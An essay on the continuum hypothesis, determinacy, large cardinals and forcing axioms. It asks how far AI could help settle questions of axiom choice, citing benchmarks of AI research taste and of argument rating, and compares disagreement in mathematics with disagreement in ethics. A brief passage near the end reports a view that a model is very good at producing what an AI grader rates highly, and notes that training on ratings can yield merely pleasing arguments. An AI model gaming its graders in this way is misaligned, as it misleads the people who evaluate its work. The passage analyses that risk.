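The axiom with the best extrinsic support is about infinite games. Each game is defined by a set A of infinite sequences of whole numbers. Two players take turns naming a whole number, forever, and each sees all the earlier moves. The first player wins if the resulting sequence is in A, and otherwise the second wins. These sequences can stand for real numbers, so A is in effect a set of reals. The game is determined if one player has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does.

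If the game stopped after a fixed number of moves, we could work backwards from the final positions to show that one player has a winning strategy. An infinite game has no final position. But suppose A is an open set, which means the first player can win only by reaching a winning position after finitely many moves. If he has no winning strategy at the start, the second player can answer each of his moves with one that still leaves him without a winning strategy. By always replying this way, the second player keeps him from ever reaching a winning position, and so wins.

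David Gale and Frank Stewart proved this in 1953. They also used the axiom of choice to construct a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. For each possible strategy, the construction picks a sequence that defeats it, and puts that sequence into A or keeps it out as required. This gives no definition of A, so one might guess that games with definable sets are always determined.

Projective determinacy (PD) is this guess applied to the projective sets. These are built from the Borel sets, which come from open sets in any number of dimensions by taking complements and combining countably many sets. Projective sets come from Borel sets by taking shadows, like the flat shadow a solid object casts on a wall, and then complements, and repeating these steps any finite number of times. Every set of reals that can be defined by referring only to whole numbers and real numbers is projective.

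### What projective determinacy answers

Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians proved that the projection of a Borel set onto a line always has a well-defined length, and that any uncountable projection is the same size as the set of all reals. They couldn't extend these results much further. In 1925 Nikolai Luzin wrote that nobody would ever know whether all projective sets have a well-defined length.

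He was right as far as ZFC is concerned. Gödel's inner model contains a projective set, only slightly more complicated than these shadows, that has no well-defined length. Robert Solovay later used forcing and an inaccessible cardinal to build a model in which every projective set has one.

PD implies that all projective sets have well-defined lengths and that every uncountable projective set is the same size as the set of reals. Morton Davis's 1964 work on the second result shows how a game can answer a question about size. We can treat real numbers as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and let A be a set of such sequences.

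1. The first player names a finite block of digits, which may be empty. The second player adds one digit, the first player adds another block, and so on. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence is in A.
2. Suppose the first player has a winning strategy. Whenever the second player chooses different digits, the result is a different sequence, and all these sequences are in A. There are as many ways to choose infinitely many digits as there are reals, so A is the same size as the set of reals.
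3. Suppose instead that the second player has a winning strategy, and let x be any sequence in A. The first player can try to spell out x, but he can't succeed, because he would then win. So at some position that agrees with x so far, the second player's strategy will answer every attempt to continue x with a wrong digit. From there on, each digit of x is the opposite of the strategy's reply to the digits before it, so the position determines x. There are only countably many positions, so A is countable.

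Projective determinacy implies that one of the players has a winning strategy in the game defined from any projective set. So if projective determinacy holds, no projective set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Martin's reasons for doubting that this is evidence for CH. Ruling out definable counterexamples doesn't rule out undefinable ones. The projective sets also aren't typical, because with the axiom of choice one can construct uncountable sets that don't contain a branching family of sequences like the one in step 2.

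### Deriving determinacy from large cardinals

For years the only support for PD came from consequences like these. In *Believing the Axioms II*, the philosopher Penelope Maddy describes the early defence of a somewhat stronger hypothesis as purely extrinsic, and quotes Martin's remark that there was no a priori evidence for that hypothesis. Large cardinal axioms were different, since even their more sceptical supporters thought that continuing the sequence of stages was part of the concept of set.

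In the 1980s Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin connected the two subjects by deriving PD from large cardinal axioms. They built on earlier work about simpler sets:

| Sets whose games are all determined | What the proof assumes beyond ZFC | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| open sets | nothing | Gale and Stewart, 1953 |
| shadows of Borel sets | a measurable cardinal | Martin, 1970 |
| Borel sets | nothing | Martin, 1975 |
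| projective sets | infinitely many Woodin cardinals | Martin and Steel, 1985 |
| all sets of reals in L(ℝ) | infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them | Woodin, 1985 |

Gödel's step-by-step construction produces L(ℝ) when it starts with all the real numbers. Itay Neeman notes in *Determinacy and Large Cardinals* that the projective sets already appear at the first stage.

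An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if we can label every subset of κ large or small so that a set is large exactly when its complement is small, single points are small, and any union of fewer than κ small sets is small.

Martin's 1970 proof replaces the original game with an easier one, in which one player must also make side moves that show, step by step, that the sequence is heading for a win for him. If he ever fails to show this, he loses immediately, so Gale and Stewart's argument applies to the easier game and one player has a winning strategy in it.

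If the player who makes the side moves has a winning strategy in the easier game, he can win the original game by keeping those moves to himself. If his opponent has the winning strategy, she must play the original game without seeing any side moves, so she makes the reply that her strategy gives for a large set of possible side moves. Such a reply always exists, because there are only countably many replies and countably many small sets can't cover all the possible side moves. If she lost the original game this way, we could choose side moves from the large sets that would defeat her winning strategy in the easier game, which is impossible.

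In the proof for projective sets, Martin and Steel used Woodin cardinals to handle the repeated projections and complements. Woodin cardinals have a technical definition, but assuming they exist is much stronger than assuming a measurable cardinal exists. In the other direction, Woodin proved that if PD holds, then for every n there is a model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals, so anyone who accepts PD has to accept that these axioms are consistent.

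### Why many set theorists accept it

Answering many questions isn't enough to justify an axiom. The axiom that every set belongs to Gödel's inner model also answers Luzin's question, but in the opposite way, and it settles CH. Most set theorists reject it because it rules out too much. For example, Dana Scott proved in 1961 that it rules out measurable cardinals.

Several other arguments support PD. It extends a pattern that ZFC proves for the simplest projective sets to all of them. It follows from large cardinal axioms, which set theorists had introduced for other reasons, and also from some axioms that don't mention games or large cardinals. Woodin also proved that if there are enough Woodin cardinals, forcing can't change the truth of any statement about L(ℝ), so this usual way of showing independence doesn't work for them.

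Determinacy has also passed a test of the sort Gödel had in mind. In the 1960s, Martin used it to prove a theorem about any property of a real number that depends only on what a computer could work out from the number's digits. For each such property, there is a real number z such that either all the reals from which a computer could work out z have the property or none of them do. Martin later recalled that he expected this to lead to a contradiction, because it seemed bound to fail for some simple property, but it held for the simple properties he tried. His 1975 proof about Borel games established the theorem in ZFC for all Borel properties.

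This is much better evidence than a list of attractive consequences, because the test could have failed. It still doesn't persuade everyone. Koellner says it is fairly common to accept ZFC but remain a pluralist about statements it leaves open, even those about projective sets, and he gives Shelah as an example.

### Why large cardinals leave CH open

Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle CH too. Azriel Lévy and Solovay proved in 1967 that measurable cardinals can't do this. They used forcing to show that CH can be either true or false in models with measurable cardinals. They needed forcing even for the true case, because Gödel's inner model, which makes CH true, contains no measurable cardinals.

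Starting with a model that has a measurable cardinal κ, we can use Cohen's method to make CH false. The pieces of information describing the new sets form a collection P, which is tiny compared with κ. Let X be a new subset of κ. For each member of κ, we record which pieces of information in P would guarantee that it belongs to X. Since P is so small, there are fewer than κ possible records, so sorting the members of κ by their records gives fewer than κ groups. One group must be large, because fewer than κ small sets can't add up to κ.

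All the members of that group have the same record, so X contains either all of them or none. X therefore either contains a large set from the original model or shares no members with one. Calling X large in the first case and small in the second gives a consistent division for the enlarged model. So κ is still measurable in that model, even though CH is false there.

A different forcing makes CH true by adding a one-to-one pairing of the real numbers with the members of the smallest uncountable cardinal. This forcing is also small compared with κ, so the same argument applies. Later work extended the result to all the standard large cardinal axioms.

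The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ironic that Gödel chose CH as a test case for his programme. Large cardinals effectively settle all questions strictly less complex than CH, and the programme fails exactly at CH.

### Forcing axioms and the case against CH

An axiom that settles CH therefore has to be of another kind. The smallest uncountable size is called ℵ₁ and the next is called ℵ₂, so CH is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. Forcing axioms state, roughly, that if forcing could add an object that meets a list of ℵ₁ requirements, then such an object already exists. Different forcing axioms apply to different kinds of forcing.

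Such an axiom refutes CH because it implies that no list of ℵ₁ real numbers is complete. Given any such list, we can imagine using forcing to add a new real number digit by digit, with the requirement that it differ somewhere from each number on the list. We can extend any finite string of digits to meet any one of these ℵ₁ requirements, so the axiom gives us a real number that differs from every number on the list.

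In the 1980s Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Shelah introduced Martin's Maximum, a forcing axiom that applies to the widest possible class of forcings. They proved that it implies there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

Woodin made a different case against CH around 2000. Large cardinals prevent forcing from changing whether statements about sets of whole numbers are true. Woodin looked for axioms that would do the same at the next level, which consists of sets built from at most ℵ₁ members and is the first where we can express CH. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that if there are enough Woodin cardinals and his strong Ω conjecture is true, then such axioms exist and all of them imply that CH is false.

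These axioms disagree about other matters. One of them, Woodin's axiom (∗), pronounced "star", concerns statements of the form "for every X there is a Y such that ..." about sets at this level. Roughly, it implies that every such statement that forcing could make true is already true. Like Martin's Maximum, it also implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers.

There is a similar case for CH, though. In 1985 Woodin proved that, given large cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of another family of statements as long as CH continues to hold. These statements assert that a set of reals with a certain property exists, and CH is essentially the only statement of this form that has this effect. The parallel may not extend much further, since part of it depends on a conjecture that could be false.

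Another objection is that (∗) makes the level of sets where CH belongs too simple. If (∗) is true, we can translate every statement about that level into a statement about sets of whole numbers, and back again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each level should be much richer than the ones below it.

For about two decades, nobody knew how (∗) was related to Martin's Maximum, or even whether both could be true. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a slightly stronger version of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). Set theorists who reject CH could now treat (∗) as a consequence of that version instead of as a separate axiom.

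The agreement between Martin's Maximum and (∗) is like the agreement between determinacy and large cardinals, but I give it less weight. The study of determinacy began with games and had no obvious connection to enormous sets. Martin's Maximum and (∗) both express the idea that whatever forcing could produce should already exist, so their agreement is less surprising.

### Woodin's later case for CH

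Woodin has since developed a programme that supports the opposite conclusion. It starts from Gödel's inner model, where CH is true and forcing-style independence doesn't arise. That model is too small to contain a measurable cardinal. Set theorists have built larger models of the same general type that contain measurable cardinals or even Woodin cardinals. But for each of these models, the axiom that every set belongs to it rules out still larger cardinals, so nobody has considered these axioms plausible.

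Woodin found that this changes at a size of cardinal called supercompact. A suitable inner model that contains a supercompact cardinal also contains every larger known kind of cardinal, provided that cardinals of that kind exist. The axiom that all sets belong to such a model, "V = Ultimate L", would therefore be compatible with all known large cardinals. It would also imply CH and rule out the kind of independence that forcing produces.

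The programme depends on showing that a model of this type exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a competing variant that has the same advantages but makes CH false, and suggests that the structure of very large cardinals inside each model might show which is right.

Scientific American (2013) quotes Koellner as saying that forcing axioms would make CH false, that the inner-model axiom would make it true, and that the two would also give different answers to many other questions. According to the article, people who want axioms to give the tidiest universe of sets may prefer Ultimate L, while those who want axioms to be the most productive source of new mathematics may prefer forcing axioms. If so, mathematicians won't settle the matter on Gödel's second ground until they agree on what counts as success.

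### Whether there is an answer

Woodin has argued both for and against the continuum hypothesis (CH), but has consistently held that it is either true or false. Koellner argues that the case for projective determinacy (PD) is already enough to reject pluralism about projective sets. He thinks further mathematics is still needed to settle questions at the level of CH.

Joel David Hamkins thinks there are many universes of sets, each with its own concept of set, and that CH is true in some and false in others. Forcing can extend any universe to one where CH is true and to another where it is false, so he compares CH to a light switch. He considers CH already settled because mathematicians know in great detail how it behaves across these universes.

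Hamkins also argues that CH will never be settled in the way Gödel wanted. The dream, as he calls it, is to find a principle that everyone finds obviously true and then prove that it implies CH or its negation. Chris Freiling proposed something like this in 1986. He imagined assigning a countable set of real numbers to each real number, then throwing two darts at the real line. A countable set is so small that the second dart should miss the set assigned to the point where the first dart lands. By symmetry, the first dart should also miss the set assigned to the second point. So for any such assignment, there should be two points with neither in the other's set.

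If CH is true, this is false. We could then order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors, and assign to each number the set of its predecessors. Of any two numbers, one comes before the other and is therefore in the other's set.

Few mathematicians accepted Freiling's principle as a refutation of CH. Critics said that intuitions about darts are reliable only for sets with well-defined lengths or areas. Hamkins expects set theorists to reject any similar proposal to settle CH. He argues that they have so much experience with universes where CH is true and universes where it is false that they will stop finding a principle obvious once they learn it rules out one kind.

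This explains the reaction to Freiling, but it proves less about extrinsic arguments. Nobody found PD obvious, and many people accepted it anyway.

A multiverse can also be too broad. If every model of ZFC counts as a legitimate universe, then "ZFC is consistent" is neither true nor false, since it is false in some models. But we can't show that any such models exist without assuming that ZFC is consistent. One remedy is to start with a universe that has many Woodin cardinals and admit only the universes that forcing connects to it. Woodin argues against this view as well. If another conjecture of his is true, all truths of a certain general form about the whole multiverse reduce to truths about a limited part of it, and he thinks the universe of sets should be too rich for that.

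Others draw the line between arithmetic and set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Large Cardinals and Determinacy* places Solomon Feferman in a long tradition of granting real existence only to the whole numbers and what reduces to them. He argued that CH isn't a definite mathematical problem, because the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too vague and nobody can make it precise without changing it. He proposed a formal system that applies the rule "every statement is either true or false" to whole numbers but not to arbitrary sets of reals, and conjectured that the system can't prove "CH is either true or false". Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. The result shows that Feferman's position is coherent, though it won't persuade someone who accepts the rule for all sets.

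The philosopher Hartry Field reached a similar view by asking what could give statements about sets a definite truth value. The way people use the word "set" doesn't seem to favor an interpretation in which CH is true over one in which it is false. Arithmetic has the same problem in principle, since logic alone doesn't rule out extra "whole numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Field suggested that the physical world might help with arithmetic by fixing what we mean by "finite", for example if time goes on forever in suitably regular steps. No comparable physical fact fixes what we mean by "all sets of real numbers".

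In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 38 per cent of those who answered a question on the continuum hypothesis accepted or leaned towards the view that it has a determinate truth value, and about 29 per cent the view that it does not. The question did not cover whether the hypothesis is true.

### What AI could add to the argument

Most extrinsic evidence consists of theorems, and AI systems are good at proving theorems. A statement like "if Martin's Maximum holds, then ..." can be an ordinary theorem with the proposed axiom as an assumption, so its Lean proof doesn't need the extra axioms that people who check such proofs usually reject. The main practical difficulty is that somebody must first define notions like Woodin cardinals in Lean. Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn formalised the independence of CH in 2020, which showed that Lean can handle this sort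 of material.

An AI system could derive consequences of forcing axioms and of V = Ultimate L far faster than people can. The most useful ones would be like Martin's theorem about properties of real numbers, a consequence of a proposed axiom that mathematicians might later prove or refute in ZFC. If one axiom had hundreds of such consequences and mathematicians proved them all in ZFC, set theorists would have the sort of evidence that Gödel described. Adding CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about whole numbers, so the tests would have to involve more complicated statements. Consequences that nobody can test would be much less useful, however many there were, because people would still have to judge which ones count in an axiom's favour.

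AI could also show that a proposed axiom is consistent relative to others. OpenAI's proof about the Partition Principle is a result of this kind, and set theorists could use a similar proof about a new axiom to judge how much they risk by adopting it. Foreman, Magidor and Shelah proved that Martin's Maximum is consistent if the existence of a supercompact cardinal is. Set theorists have long suspected that no weaker assumption is enough, and proving this would be a natural task for an AI system. Such proofs would help with Koellner's first problem, consistency, but not with choosing between axioms that are equally safe.

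The most dramatic contribution AI could make would be to derive a contradiction from a proposed axiom, as Kenneth Kunen once did. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed as an axiom that some map from the whole universe of sets into itself, other than the one that sends each set to itself, keeps every true statement true. Kunen soon proved that ZFC rules out such a map. Mathematicians still use large cardinal axioms that are only slightly weaker.

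A derivation of a contradiction is finite, so Lean could check it and nobody would have to trust the system that found it. For example, if an AI system derived a contradiction from the existence of ten Woodin cardinals, that would also refute PD, one of the best-supported additions to ZFC, because PD implies that there is a model of ZFC with ten Woodin cardinals. A long search that found no contradiction would be weaker evidence, because the shortest one might be too long for any computer to write down.

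The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, so a search for contradictions cannot settle it directly. A contradiction could at most rule out one of the stronger axioms that people have used to argue about it.

AI has done very little work of this kind so far. In Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's October release, which covers 103 groups of papers, the logic titles cover subjects such as the Turing degrees, which classify sets of whole numbers by how hard they are to compute. The subjects closest to the debate about axioms are the Partition Principle and Shelah's categoricity conjecture. None of the titles mentions CH, determinacy or forcing axioms, but the selection leaves out most of the release.

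Set theorists have said little about it either. Karagila compares replacing mathematicians with bots to replacing a chef with kitchen tools, but he is writing about mathematical research in general and doesn't discuss new axioms. His complaint about the Partition Principle preprint may still be relevant, because a theorem counts as extrinsic evidence for an axiom partly because it sheds light on its subject, and set theorists can't judge that from a proof they can't follow.

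## Whether the success extends to questions without proofs

Nobody has measured how well AI systems choose axioms, because a test would need answers that set theorists agree on. AI safety research and philosophy have the same difficulty, and researchers in those fields have partly worked around it by comparing a model's judgements with those of experts.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four to each question. They scored alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

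Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if some researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers who were not in the same discussion agreed with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.

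The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60 per cent of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so this score is at the edge of what luck could produce. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the best at other kinds of work.

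A specific bias explains some of the failure. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models tended to reward the better answer anyway. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so given its overall score, it can have got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The bias looks fixable, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

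The test is only indirect evidence about judging axioms. Its answers record what some researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which ones worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough for people or models to form a considered opinion. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

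The filtering matters even more for questions like the continuum hypothesis (CH), because experts disagree about CH, and Baig and colleagues had to remove most of the cases where experts disagreed. A model that scored 100 per cent on TASTE would have shown that it could recognise what confident experts prefer, but that doesn't help when confident experts disagree with each other.

### Other tests of taste

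Researchers often call this kind of judgement "taste", and results on other tests of it are more mixed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on choices that come up during long research and engineering tasks. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the two options in both orders, which independent guesses would achieve 25 per cent of the time. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. Because of the stricter scoring, this is a much better result than Fable 5's similar score on TASTE.

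*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later human research as the standard. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and together wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers from 2026. The proposals covered many of the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Matching human papers is a doubtful measure, since a good new idea would match none of them. But experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which were AI-written, and they gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

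Political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the reverse. The newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds human experts'. *TasteVal* (2026) is another such comparison. Whether models are weaker at choosing questions or at planning how to answer them seems to depend on the field and the scoring method.

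Taste in mathematics includes knowing which statements are worth conjecturing. Computers have done some of this since the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities about graphs. It kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in its collection and, for at least one of them, gave a tighter bound than all its earlier conjectures. Mathematicians found some of these conjectures interesting enough to publish proofs of them. The rule roughly substituted for taste because examples could eliminate bad conjectures, and a proof could later confirm a good one. Finding a contradiction can similarly eliminate an inconsistent axiom, but this test would eliminate neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation.

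### Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy is closer to the debate about axioms, because its main questions have no agreed answers and no agreed method for finding them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the Riemann hypothesis as a contrasting example. The paper works around the lack of agreed answers by testing whether models can judge arguments, since two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a certain objection to it is weak.

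One of their examples is about deriving a moral conclusion from plain facts. Suppose Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. Then Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like facts about Aunt Dahlia. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is poor because the premise only describes what she believes, and three expert raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critique is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the poor objection 0.9 and called it excellent.

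Newer models do better on tests of conceptual reasoning. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests: rating 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, keeping stated beliefs logically consistent, and answering questions in decision theory. Random guessing scores 0, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91 because the human ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Fable 5 already got 98 per cent of the decision theory questions right. By a loose estimate, models will start to reach the ceiling on rating arguments in about a year.

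These tests give some evidence on whether skill at proof and skill at judgement go together, which greatly affects how much we can infer from AI's proofs. Models that were better in general were also better at rating arguments, as one would expect if both depend on a shared ability. But Cooper and colleagues also compared 2025 models with and without "thinking", the long reasoning before an answer that companies train mainly on mathematics and code, and found that it made little difference. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, on a measure where random ratings scored 0.173. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to philosophy.

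So the correlation probably exists, but it may come from what models learn by reading rather than from practising proofs. If so, a system's general ability is better evidence about its judgement than its record in Lean is. But the comparison is more than a year old, and training may have changed since.

Even a high score would mostly show agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. Judging arguments well also doesn't always lead to a conclusion. Set theorists on both sides of the continuum hypothesis can agree about which arguments are good and still weigh them differently.

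### Whether the gap will close

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. AI models also fell short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

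The opposing argument is that people have called many such gaps fundamental shortly before they closed. At the olympiad, AI went from silver-medal level with hand-translated problems in 2024 to full marks in 2026. AI scores for judging philosophical arguments have risen steadily, which suggests that this gap is closing too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

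This is a good reason not to treat 60 per cent on TASTE as a lasting limit, but a weaker reason to expect AI to settle CH. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so developers could tell when a model was improving, even when it wrote in ordinary language. In philosophy, they can measure progress only until a model agrees with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. Beyond that point, a model with better judgement than the experts would get the same score as one whose judgement was merely different.

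Training on ratings could also produce arguments that please the raters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Lean would reject a persuasive but false proof, but people would have to judge an equally persuasive case for an axiom, and they might have no better test than how convincing it seemed.

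### Disagreement in ethics and in mathematics

If AI systems became excellent at arguing about axioms and set theorists still disagreed, some people would conclude that the disputed questions had never had correct answers. Philosophers have long argued about whether this inference is sound, mostly in connection with ethics.

People have never agreed on whether it can be right to kill one innocent person to save five. In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that such disagreements are better explained by people approving of the way of life they grew up with than by everyone perceiving the same moral facts, but mostly badly. Mathematics seems different because a proof usually settles the disagreement.

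But a proof ends an argument only among people who accept its axioms. Early in the twentieth century, several leading mathematicians rejected the axiom of choice, and L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the rule that every statement is either true or false. The dispute about CH continues more than 60 years after it was proved independent. So if lasting disagreement over first principles shows that ethics has no objective truths, it should show the same about set theory. Someone who thinks CH is true or false despite the disagreement needs another argument against objective truth in ethics.

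Ethics and set theory also use similar methods. In ethics, people often test a general principle against their judgements about particular cases and adjust whichever seems less secure, a process John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Set theorists do much the same when they judge an axiom by its consequences. They have an advantage, though, because some consequences of determinacy were later proved without it, and it's hard to think of a moral principle that has passed a similar test.

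Nearly everyone accepts that torturing people for fun is wrong, just as nearly all mathematicians accept arithmetic and most accept ZFC. Mathematicians may still seem to disagree much less than people do about ethics, but most of them can avoid disagreeing about CH because their work never depends on it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, compared with 38 per cent who thought CH has a determinate truth value, though far fewer people answered the question about CH.

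The comparison doesn't prove that ethics has objective truths. A pluralist about set theory can accept every step and conclude that neither set theory nor ethics has uniquely correct first principles.

### Clarke-Doane's argument

Justin Clarke-Doane (2020), in *Morality and Mathematics*, agrees that the axioms of mathematics are no more self-evident than moral principles, and that disagreement doesn't distinguish mathematics from morality. He thinks the two subjects differ in what happens when we become pluralists about them.

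His model is geometry. Through a point not on a given line, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one line that never meets the given line, and hyperbolic geometry allows infinitely many. Mathematicians once argued about which answer was true. Now they say that each is true of its own kind of space, and the only question left is which kind physical space is.

A pluralist can treat CH in the same way. On the multiverse view, CH is true in some universes of sets and false in others, so set theorists who seemed to disagree about it were describing different universes. A set theorist can work in both kinds of universe without contradicting herself.

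The same idea can be applied to morality. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and using his organs. An act is U-right if it produces the most well-being overall, and K-right if it never uses a person merely as a means. Suppose also that killing the patient is U-right but not K-right, and that both properties are equally real, like the two kinds of space. The surgeon can know all this and still not know whether to operate, because she can't operate in one moral universe and refrain in another.

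Adding that she "ought" to refrain doesn't help, because a pluralist will say that there are also several kinds of ought, and that she ought to refrain in one sense and to operate in another. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whether an act is good remains an open question however fully we describe it in natural terms. Clarke-Doane extends this to moral descriptions, arguing that even when we know an act is good, whether to do it is still an open question.

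He concludes that mathematics and ethics are opposites in one respect. Mathematics may describe things that really exist, but questions like CH don't have just one right answer. No fact answers questions about what to do, yet we can't resolve them by saying that both sides are right.

Set theorists also face practical questions, such as which axioms to spend their careers on. Clarke-Doane holds that if pluralism is true, such questions are what remains of the dispute about CH. No theorem can answer them, because they are about what to do.

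### How moral realists can respond

Realists can refuse to be pluralists about ethics. They might say that U-rightness and K-rightness exist trivially, since anyone can define a property, but that it doesn't follow that each has an equal claim to guide the surgeon. Matti Eklund explored one way to defend this in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Perhaps what a word like "ought" refers to depends on its role in settling what to do. If so, any community that uses a word in that role is talking about the same property as we are. If its members apply the word to different acts, they are disagreeing with us. The difficulty is to explain how a word's role could single out one property from all the candidates.

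Other realists deny that the surgeon's question stays open. T. M. Scanlon compares truths about reasons with truths about sets, and he holds that a rational person who judges that she has conclusive reason to do something will normally intend to do it. On this view, if the surgeon has concluded that she ought, all things considered, to refrain, then still asking whether to refrain shows confusion or weakness of will. Clarke-Doane can reply that this describes how rational people behave without showing that any fact makes their decision correct. Much of the dispute is about whether someone who has decided what she ought to do still has to decide what to do.

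The surgeon's persistence would count as evidence for realism under David Enoch's argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). When she deliberates, she tries to find the right answer, which makes little sense if there isn't one. Enoch thinks we're justified in believing in whatever deliberation requires, much as physicists are justified in believing in particles that their explanations require. A sceptic will answer that needing something to exist is not evidence that it does.

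Realists can also question the mathematical half of the contrast. Woodin thinks CH is either true or false. If he is right, it is a mistake to say that each side describes its own universe of sets, just as it would be a mistake to say this of two sides in a dispute about surgery. Clarke-Doane's contrast therefore depends on pluralism about sets, which an independence proof doesn't establish.

### Which disagreements AI can remove

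AI's results bear on one step in the comparison, the claim that mathematics also contains lasting disagreement. Some mathematical disagreement exists only because nobody has found a proof. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, for example, showed that many confident computer scientists were wrong. AI is quickly removing this kind of disagreement, but it hasn't affected disagreement about which axioms to start from.

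As of 2026, AI has closed hundreds of mathematical questions and no moral ones. This does not show that mathematics is more objective than ethics, because the proof checker limited the successes to questions whose axioms everyone had already agreed on. The fair comparison is with moral questions where people have already agreed on the principles, and logic can settle some of those too. Cooper and colleagues note that it is not a philosophical question whether a list of principles for a voting system is consistent.

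Real disputes usually mix the two kinds of disagreement. When Baig and colleagues analysed their researchers' recorded discussions, 32 per cent of the disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 per cent, the researchers put different weights on importance, novelty and practicality. Better information would resolve most of the first group, and experiments much of the second, but neither would settle how much novelty ought to count.

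Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from 1984, shows how far a proof can take a moral dispute. It compares three possible populations:

| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people with well-being of 10 each |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 10, and 100 more at 4 |
| B | the same 200 people, all at 8 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has more well-being in total and shares it equally. So B should be better than A. But many people think B is worse, since everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. Repeating the steps leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than A.

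Lean could check this argument easily, and an AI system could find many more like it. The proof shows that the three judgements are inconsistent if "better than" is transitive, but it doesn't show which one to reject. Freiling's argument about darts left set theorists with a similar choice, and most of them rejected his principle.

Proofs like these can change the principles people start from. Someone who finds that a principle leads to the repugnant conclusion may abandon the principle, much as mathematicians would abandon an axiom with an unacceptable consequence. Others, including some utilitarians, respond to the same proof by accepting the conclusion.
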